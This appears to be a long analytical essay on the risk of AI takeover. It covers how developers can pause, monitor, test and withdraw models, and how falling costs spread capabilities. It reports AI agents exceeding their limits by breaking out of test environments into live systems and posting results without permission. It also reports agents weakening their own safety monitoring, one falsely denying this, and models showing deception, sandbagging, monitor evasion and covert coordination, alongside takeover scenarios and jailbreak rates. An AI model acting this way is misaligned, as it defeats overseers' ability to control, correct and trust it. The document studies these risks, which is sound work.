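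Security experts disagreed about the forecast. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who considers a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thinks persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Both could be right, since an attacker can do great damage to systems without controlling them.

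An AI swarm would also need somewhere to run. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that ordinary botnets cost little to maintain, while a swarm needs models and compute. A company that supplies the model can monitor the swarm and cut it off. With open-weight models, the supplier loses that control, but someone still has to pay for the computing.

A misaligned system could avoid this problem if its owners already gave it money and compute for legitimate work. In an essay that Axios covered in January, Amodei pointed out that AI companies have large data centres, know how to use their models, and may be able to influence as many as hundreds of millions of users. A model that ran research at such a company would start with access to some of these resources and might gain more by doing useful work and earning its owners' trust.

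An AI system that could influence people might gain access to whatever they control. Anthropic warns that highly automated organisations could manipulate people with individually tailored messages on a scale that no human team could match. A misaligned system could do the same for its own purposes. Persuading the few people who decide whether to keep it running might be enough, especially if their company depended on the system.

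Another constraint on AI systems is that they currently depend on people to build chips, run power stations and repair data centres. A system that destroyed or disabled human society would soon lose the hardware it runs on. If robots could do all this work and build more robots, the system would no longer need people. Anthropic thinks advanced robotics might soon follow recursive self-improvement, although a robot workforce would still take time to build.

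### Sudden takeover and gradual loss of control

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story in which an AI system deliberately takes over. According to Conitzer, the system's thoughts come to differ from human thoughts in content as well as wording, much as scientific language differs from everyday explanations. Safeguards that look for dangerous thoughts therefore miss them. The system takes over through rather ordinary actions, presumably so that readers can follow them and find them convincing.

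Christiano's 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like* describes a less dramatic process, in which people can lose control without any single system planning a takeover. AI is better at achieving what people can measure than what they want. For example, a police force might use it to reduce reported crime without reducing crime itself. As more institutions rely on such systems, the measured results keep improving while people understand less of what is happening and find it harder to change course.

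The essay also describes how a gradual loss of control can end in a sudden crisis. Some systems may learn to seek influence because this worked well in training. They cooperate while it is useful to them, until a war, natural disaster or other shock causes many of them to fail or turn against people at once. By then, people may depend on them too much to recover.

Yudkowsky and Soares's story depends much more than Christiano's on one system gaining a decisive advantage, which makes premise 2 important. Christiano's scenario could happen during a slow takeoff. There would probably be more warnings, but each might seem minor, and acting on one would mean giving up a system that people found useful. Preserving the ability to run essential services without AI would help against gradual dependence, but much less against a system that could already defeat everyone who opposed it.

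In Cotra's scenario, people's dependence on AI makes a takeover possible. After a company called Magma releases an AI model called Alex, many copies of Alex advance science and technology so quickly that people understand less and less of what the copies are doing. At first, each copy does best by giving people what they appear to want, but once people have lost enough control, seizing power becomes the better strategy.

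The course of such a scenario also depends on what kind of AI the loop produces. Conitzer sorts the outcomes imagined by people at his workshop into three levels. At the first, a stronger version of today's AI still acts mainly through computers, so better computer security, including in automated laboratories, would help a lot.

At the second level, AI acts directly in the physical world and might build its own factories and send out space probes. People could still understand its reasoning, even if they could no longer stop it.

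At the third level, people can no longer understand how the AI thinks about the world. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a preference about dinner or a walk, but it cannot understand a decision like that. A third-level AI might want to know what people thought of its plans and be unable to get a useful answer. Even if the AI was well aligned, people might then lose meaningful control, because they might still have an off switch but would not know when to use it.

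Conitzer sees hints of the third level in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Others doubt this level is possible because they think people can eventually understand anything, however slowly. Conitzer is less sure, and suggests that quantum physics may already be at the limits of what people can understand intuitively. He doesn't know of anyone who has thought much about which level a real intelligence explosion would reach. That makes it hard to choose safety measures, since better computer security would do little against an AI whose plans nobody could understand.

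### What could stand in the way

Much of the world will not speed up just because AI research does. Anthropic points out that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use" or bring an election forward. Factories also take time to build. This is an objection to premise 4, because if power takes years to accumulate, people have time to respond even when capability grows within months.

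Physical bottlenecks would most slow a takeover that needs new factories or large physical experiments. Breaking into computers and persuading people can happen much faster. Delays also affect the people trying to respond. If a government must wait for an election or a long legislative process, both the misaligned system and its opponents can use those months. A system that appeared trustworthy could also wait while people built the factories for it. Physical bottlenecks therefore make a takeover within weeks less likely, but they may only postpone one that people fail to notice.

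Another objection is that intelligence is not power. The cleverest people do not usually run governments or companies, and a brilliant plan may fail because nobody with money or authority supports it. Greg Notch of the security company Expel made a related complaint to Sabin about the swarm warning, saying that people can invent endless disasters if they don't have to explain how they would happen. If ability does not bring power, premise 4 is false, and a successor could be extraordinarily good at research without being able to take over.

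A developer could, however, run the successor as a huge workforce, which makes a single clever person a poor comparison. People are also already giving AI systems access to code, money and important decisions. It is therefore plausible that great ability would bring considerable power, but this does not explain how that power would become decisive. The AISI test covers only one early step, gaining access to a network without active defenders, and no experiment has tested the whole path to a takeover. Much depends on whether people give AI systems more authority faster than they learn when to distrust them.

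Many AI systems might also keep one another in check. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. If several systems had similar abilities and different aims, none could easily take over, which would defeat premise 4. If they could also find hidden faults in each other's successors during training, premise 3 would be less plausible too.

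Using AI systems to defend against other AI systems works only if the defenders are independent of each other and capable enough, which becomes less likely if one developer pulls far ahead.

 Suppose each of ten systems has a 50% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%, but if they all miss the same faults, it is still 50%. Copies of one model are likely to be closer to the second case, and models from different companies may still share weaknesses because they learn from similar data.

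Systems that are supposed to check each other might also cooperate. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. Even rival systems might make agreements that left people out. Competition among AI systems could then prevent any one of them from taking over and still not give control back to people.

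## What a developer that holds the model can limit

A developer has the most control over a model while nobody else has the weights. The model then runs only on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can stop a training run, take away one of the model's tools or close a user's account. These steps help only if the developer notices a problem in time.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) analyses loss of control with a method from safety-critical industries. In this method, a controller makes decisions, sensors supply it with information, and actuators carry the decisions out. Control can fail in any of these parts, or because a signal arrives too late. An AI developer's sensors are its tests and monitoring, and its actuators are the ways it can pause, restrict or withdraw a model. Barrett and colleagues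 have not yet fully extended the method to AI that improves itself, where the system being controlled changes with every generation.

The table covers the stages from a model's training to its withdrawal. The premises come from the original argument: large gains within months (2), aims that do not reliably match the intended ones (3), and capability that becomes power before people can respond (4).

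| Stage | What the developer can stop | What it has to know | Premises weakened | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The run, or the compute for the next one | That the model is becoming dangerous | 2, 3 | The danger appears only later |
| Use inside the company | Access to research work, tools and the internet | What the model is doing over a whole task | 2, 3, 4 | The model gets round the monitoring |
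| Testing | The move to the next stage | Whether good behaviour will last outside the test | 3 | The model behaves differently in tests |
| Limited release | Who uses the model, and for what | Who the users are | 4 | Others soon build something similar |
| General release | Single requests, tasks or accounts | Which few uses are harmful | 4 | Harmful uses get lost among ordinary ones |
| Withdrawal | All use through the developer's service | That something is wrong, and who has copies | 4 | Someone else has the weights |

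### From gradual release to stricter rules

In 2019, OpenAI initially published only a smaller version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text. The company later called this "outsized caution", according to The Decoder. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagreed, arguing that the staged release already followed the gradual approach that OpenAI came to favour.

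OpenAI explained that approach in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is generally smarter than humans. It wanted to release increasingly powerful systems so that people and institutions could adjust while the stakes were fairly low. OpenAI thought a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe, but it expected the final stages to go quickly. It therefore wanted developers to coordinate on slowing down at critical moments. It also wanted public standards for when to stop a training run, release a model or withdraw one.

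A reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, pointed out that this reasoning does not support developing AI at full speed. A developer that wanted society to adapt would not release a new system until people had adjusted to the last one and researchers had learned all they could from it. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot the following February.

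One possible defence of moving fast now is that time during a takeoff is more valuable than time before it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* discusses this view, and adds that a ban on large training runs would let unused computing power build up. Developers could then use it all at once when the ban ended, which might cause a sudden jump in capabilities. But moving fast now to have more time later makes sense only if developers do slow down later.

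By 2025, OpenAI had written more specific rules in its *Preparedness Framework*, which rates how dangerous a model's abilities are. If a model reaches the "High" level, the company must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. If it reaches "Critical", the company also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

OpenAI first faced the stricter requirement in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in its upcoming model, Astra, and had paused internal work that did not meet tougher security requirements. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Its attention then moved from how to release a model to whether it was safe to keep training one. By the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*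 had proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any leading-edge run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions.

### Stopping a training run

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into live systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it improved security and extended its monitoring. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

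A developer can therefore interrupt its own loop at short notice, although it took a real break-in and early signs of Astra's hacking ability to make OpenAI do so. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models, after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access.

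A fixed delay, even one of two weeks, matters more as the loop speeds up. Adding two weeks of checks to each model lowers the number of generations per year from about 4.3 to 3.7 if a model takes 12 weeks to build, and from 52 to about 17 if it takes one week. Compulsory checks therefore weaken premise 2 most when the loop is fastest, which is also when a developer gives up the most speed by doing them.

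### Watching models at work inside the company

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for long periods. Once employees began using it, it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case it got past limits on outside access and posted a result on a public website, although it had been told to report only in the company's internal chat.

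OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from these failures. It also added monitoring that follows a whole task, because a series of steps can have an unacceptable result even if each step looks harmless. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

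By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). ABC News then reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents in two recent cases had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents later falsely denied doing this. OpenAI suggested that the agents might have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Cases like these are especially worrying because a developer can correct many other kinds of misbehaviour as long as its monitoring works.

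Monitoring also has to be fast. In August, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes after its system detected suspicious activity. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expected them to pause the work. In that hour, an AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person, as in Forethought's scenario, could do work that would take a person 30 hours.

By November, OpenAI had automated part of the response. According to EconoTimes, the system now pauses the work by itself if a research model reaches the internet. Software called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the most capable research models stop, so a model could not keep running by crashing it.

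OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the AI work it covers. If a company with a fixed supply of chips used all of them for monitored AI research, it could run about 17% less research labour than without monitoring. With the λ of 0.6 from the growth equation, progress would be about 10% slower. That slowdown is worth accepting if the monitoring works, though a rival could avoid it by skipping monitoring.

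### Testing

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The best-known model to fail is GPT-6.1 Astra. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. OpenAI dropped the release on 28 September.

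*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its original instructions without checking back. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, its most aligned model to date. The case supports premise 3 because it shows that a good result for one generation doesn't guarantee a good result for the next, but it also weakens the premise because the tests caught the problem.

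Tests are less reliable if a fault is rare or the model can hide it. If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, a test with 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing the fault. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra. A test of that size would almost certainly reveal a fault that common, provided that the model behaves in the simulation as it would in real work.

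Other results show why this condition matters. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the test's own security systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor, because its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, is less likely to contain incriminating information.

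When testers told the model to underperform, it did so without being caught, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. Because the testers had asked for this behavior, it is evidence of the model's abilities rather than its aims. It still makes clean test results less reassuring, since a model with the same abilities and bad aims might produce them too.

Testing can even cause the harm it is meant to detect. To learn whether a model can break into computer systems, a developer has to let it try, and a mistake in the setup can give the model access to real systems. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September 2026. Testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and the models broke into outside organisations' systems.

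Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar break-in, which Meta traced to an error by an independent testing company. In all these cases, the barrier around the test failed first, and the model's judgement did not make up for that failure.

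### Limited and general release

A developer that has finished testing can still choose who gets the model first. OpenAI planned to give access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and then to more people who defend computer systems. Defenders could then find and repair weaknesses before attackers had an equally good tool. This weakens premise 4, but only for a while. OpenAI expects such abilities not to stay with a few American companies for long.

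After general release, the model still runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can refuse requests, stop tasks and close accounts. But the few harmful uses are hard to find among a huge number of ordinary ones. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, including monitoring across conversations.

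Refusing users' requests does not stop a model from taking unauthorised actions on its own, so OpenAI also monitors released Astra models for such actions. In ChatGPT and Codex, the monitor can pause a task and prompt the user to review it. This is a weaker check than a review by the developer's security staff, because the user may know little about the risk and want the work finished.

### Withdrawing a model

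Some dangers appear only after a model is released, so *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed that developers prepare in advance to restrict or shut down models already in use.

In the most prominent withdrawal so far, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic could comply because customers used the models through its service and never had the weights. A government with authority over a developer can therefore use that developer's control too. The models were unavailable for less than three weeks, though, and permanently withdrawing one would be much harder once hospitals or banks relied on it.

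Nobody can withdraw a model in this way once other people have downloaded the weights. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this reason for delaying an open-weight model for more safety tests. Samaa TV quotes him as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

A developer cannot recall ideas either. The result that OpenAI's long-running model posted without permission was a better way to train a small language model in the NanoGPT contest. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and several record-setting entries later used the method. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which found the post while another company was testing the model. The method thus helped a competitor's AI train models faster, even though OpenAI had not released the model that discovered it.

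### Why release rules leave the loop running

A fast takeoff would begin inside a company. A successor model starts to speed up research once the developer's staff use it, and it could help build the next model before any customer had used it. Limits on outside access would not interrupt this process. They would slow it only by reducing the income that pays for new chips, and that would take too long to matter in a takeoff of a few months.

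Stricter release rules could leave the public less prepared. Suppose a company builds a new model every month and tests each one for three months before release. When the public gets a model, the company already has one three generations newer. If the tests take six months, the public is six generations behind. OpenAI argued for gradual release in 2023 on the grounds that people adapt by using successive systems. If a company holds models back but keeps using them internally, people have less chance to adapt, and the next release may be a much bigger jump.

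Defenders of controlled development can reply that developers now restrict internal use as well. Ray reports Jain as saying that OpenAI wants to keep its models safe during internal development as well as after release. GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it. A rule like this does limit the loop, because a model that fails the tests cannot help build its successor. It is also the hardest rule for a developer to follow, since the developer gives up its best research tool.

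OpenAI's written rules did not fully cover this danger. In November, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. Under the 2025 framework, a High rating requires safeguards before deployment, but only a Critical rating requires them throughout development. GPT-6.2 Astra is also rated Critical for hacking, so OpenAI has to apply safeguards during its development anyway. A model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking might not trigger the stricter requirement until much later. OpenAI has said it will revise the framework to cover training and deployment together.

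OpenAI also expects AI to do most security work soon, including defending against other AI, so that safeguards improve along with the models. This could help people keep up with a fast loop, but they would then depend on the defending models being trustworthy, which premise 3 calls into question.

### Stolen weights

All these measures assume that nobody has stolen the weights. A thief with enough hardware could run the model without the developer's monitoring or off switch, and could use it to build a successor. The developer might not know that a second copy existed.

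A model's weights are data that thieves can copy quickly. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second can transfer one terabyte of weights in about 13 minutes. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes about nine days, which leaves far more time to notice it. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies of the weights that it saves during training. Encryption protects stored files, but the company generally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an insider or intruder with enough access could still take them.

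Models with strong hacking skills make theft more likely. An outside attacker could use one to break in, and a misaligned model might try to copy itself out of the developer's systems.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without the weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. According to its *Security* news page, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign. Keeping a model internal prevents distillation, but protecting the weights better does not.

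### Commercial pressure and the view from outside

Restraint slows a developer's work and costs it money. OpenAI said that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to continue. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

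OpenAI's rules allow it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after it confirms that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The clause makes some sense for misuse, because holding back a model prevents less harm if criminals can already use a rival's similar, unprotected one. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a rival's carelessness does not make a developer's own misaligned model any safer.

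The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is the best evidence that a developer will sometimes put safety first under this pressure. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision delayed its next major model by only a few weeks. No company has yet had to choose between safety and a lead of a year or more.

Outsiders also find it hard to judge how well a developer is using its control. Anthropic removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's assessment. At OpenAI, employees can propose safety incidents for public disclosure, but any disagreement goes to the company's own Safety Advisory Group. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents had escaped from testing environments. OpenAI had published only 19 cases by mid-October. The two counts may use different definitions, but the public cannot easily check either.

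New laws provide some outside scrutiny, but they often build on safety frameworks that the companies wrote themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks of 12 AI companies and note that legislation increasingly treats them as a way to hold the companies to account. A vague promise in a framework could then become a vague legal duty.

Defenders answer that outsiders can work inside the companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes an arrangement under which METR and three other organisations evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure site at the company. They can also speak to employees, and the arrangement has rules for conflicts of interest and for publishing results. With this access, they could notice problems that the company had missed or played down. OpenAI's leaders would still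 decide whether to stop a model, and under the *Preparedness Framework* they can reject their own safety group's advice, subject to oversight by a board committee.

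## How falling costs spread the same capability

A developer can restrain only its own models. Its restraint protects other people until someone less careful builds or downloads a model that can do the same things, and doing so costs less every year.

### The cost of building an equal model

The cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls for two reasons. Chips do more calculations per dollar, and better software needs fewer calculations for the same result. The two gains multiply:

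yearly fall in cost = hardware gain × software gain

Suppose a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, and each year's software needs a third as much compute as the last to reach the same capability. The cost of that capability then falls by a factor of 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 a year, or about 74 in three years. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.35 million three years from now.

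Costs fell at a similar rate in older examples. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of almost four each year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

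More recent estimates are higher, mainly because of software. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that hardware performance per dollar has grown by an average of 1.49 times a year since 2023. According to Epoch AI, it grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. For software, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The table applies these rates to the same $100 million run.

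| Hardware gain per year | Software gain per year | Combined gain per year | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 3 | 4.2 | $1.35 million |
| 1.49 | 2 | 3.0 | $3.8 million |
| 1.49 | 10 | 14.9 | $30,000 |
| 1.49 | 50 | 74.5 | $240 |

The last row is hard to believe, and a rate that holds for one year may not hold for three. But even the slowest case makes the run affordable for a small company.

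These figures cover only the compute for one successful run. A developer also has to pay for staff, data and failed experiments, and know the methods. Leading companies now publish much less about their methods. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. New methods therefore spread through leaks, through researchers who change jobs, and through other people having the same idea. Some improvements may also help only in large training runs, in which case a small developer would get less than the full software gain.

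### The cost of running a model

Training costs limit who can build a model, and running costs limit how many copies anyone can use and for how long. Someone who downloads the weights of an existing model pays to run it but not to train it.

That cost is falling quickly too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by a factor of about 13 each year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question, roughly 725 times less.

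The price of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by a factor of about 75 a year, and slows to a factor of about 5 a year after two years. This is possibly because a company can charge extra while it has no competition, in which case part of the early fall would come from shrinking profit margins and not from lower running costs. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that prices fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms.

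Low running costs let people with little money use a dangerous ability. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a test in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the weaknesses from security fixes that had not yet reached users.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes, more reassuringly, that open models are less of a threat than they appear because the leading companies' own models also get cheaper at every level of performance. Both models in the 725-fold example came from OpenAI. This is a good argument that customers have less reason to switch, although Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, found that Kimi sold for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and scored only three points lower on a general index. The argument is weaker on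 safety, because a cheaper OpenAI model still comes with OpenAI's monitoring and so is no substitute for someone who wants an unmonitored model.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, which lets a trailing developer skip much of the work that went into the stronger model. The original developer had to find out how to get good answers, often by having the model attempt hard problems many times and rewarding the attempts that worked. Collecting those answers and training another model on them takes far less compute.

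In an early example from Ho, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT, with 40% fewer weights and about 3% of the training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute needed to train BERT first. BERT was also tiny by current standards, so the same saving may not apply to a leading model.

Distillation helps a follower come close to the leader, but a follower that only imitates has nothing left to copy once it catches up. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that distillation shortens the expensive last step from a strong model to a nearly leading one, and that each Western advance gives Chinese developers another model to distill. It attributes the Chinese lead in open models only partly to distillation, because Chinese companies also have excellent researchers and strong models of their own. Sequoia is an investor, so it has a stake in who wins this competition.

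A developer that keeps its model internal to prevent distillation gives up the income from selling it. During a fast takeoff, the developer might well accept that loss, since the model could be worth more for research than as a product.

### Wider access and a higher frontier

Cheaper training helps the richest developers as well as the poorest. Pilz and colleagues express this with a simple formula:

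p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on compute. The function f_h converts that money into a number of calculations, and f_a converts the calculations into performance, p. As hardware and software improve, a developer needs less money for the same performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The developer also gets more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

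Suppose a new capability takes a $1 billion training run, and three developers can spend $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million. The richest gets the capability immediately and has moved on to something better by the time the others get it. If costs fall by a factor of 4.2 a year, the second developer gets it after about 19 months and the third after almost five years. If costs fall by a factor of 14.9 a year, the waits are about 10 months and two and a half years.

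The richest developers also keep raising their budgets. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training leading models is growing 3.5 times a year. Each dollar also buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, so training compute should grow about 5.2 times a year, close to the 5 times Epoch measures. The cost of matching today's best model therefore keeps falling, even though the next one will cost more to build.

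This supports part of the case for controlled development, because a few large companies will usually be the first to encounter a new danger, and watching them covers the worst risks for a while. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to spread, including the ability to evade human control, so they want governments to use that time to prepare.

Leaders can also use the time for defence. Anthropic first restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). This works less well where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable biological model might not find a cure for a poison that a weaker model designed.

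The leader's advantage can also disappear. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by spending more on that task, and everyone else catches up. If AI research had a similar limit, the leader would eventually reach it and the others would catch up.

### How far behind the followers are

The best open-weight models give a rough measure of how quickly capabilities spread, because anyone with enough hardware can run them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight scores on a general index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached them. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

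Kimi lagged by only 64 days when its developer, Moonshot, published the weights on 4 November. The lag has grown since then because no one has released a better open-weight model. Most of the major releases since 2024 that Raschka lists were two to six months behind when they came out.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares models on a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking and related skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on this version, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

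| What the comparison covers | Open-weight model | Time behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| General ability, 3 December (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, best American model | 6 months |
| Cybersecurity, October (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The gap in cybersecurity has narrowed since last year. In July, AISI estimated it at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) finds that the July estimate has broadly held. Kimi now does about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a model from June, on three simulated networks.

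Forecasts of a longer lead have held up poorly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Amodei put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on important general tests. Those were not hacking tests, though, and the later cybersecurity figures are at the low end of Amodei's range.

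Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the general public because the model could write complete attacks by itself. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests. The researchers work for a competitor of Zhipu, but Epoch's scores also put GLM-5.3 only slightly below Mythos Preview.

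Public test scores may make the followers look closer than they are. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by 4–6 months on tests with public questions but by 8–10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch tested AI on its own staff's work, open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

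Leading companies may also have had better models internally before releasing them. If a company uses a model for two months before release and an open-weight model matches it three months after release, the company's real lead is five months. During a takeoff, this internal lead is what matters, and outsiders cannot measure it.

Even so, the followers are closer than their budgets would suggest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute last year as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined. With a tenth of the budget and the same software, a developer would be about 10 months behind if the cost of a given capability fell by a factor of 14.9 a year, and 19 months behind if it fell by a factor of 4.2. The measured lags are mostly shorter. Distillation, growing budgets or the followers' own good ideas could explain part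 of the difference.

### What a lead is worth

The size of a three-month lead depends on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every D months, a developer that is M months ahead leads by a factor of 2^(M/D). METR's latest estimate is that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a three-month lead is a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8. If the leader can complete tasks that take a person 27 hours, the follower can complete tasks that take a person about 15 hours.

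Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) does the same calculation with slower growth. It puts open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed models and the doubling time of closed models at 5.5 months, which gives closed models a lead of a factor of 1.74. With METR's newer doubling time, the same lag would give a factor of 2.3.

| Doubling time | Three months ahead | Six months ahead |
|---|---|---|
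| 5.5 months | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
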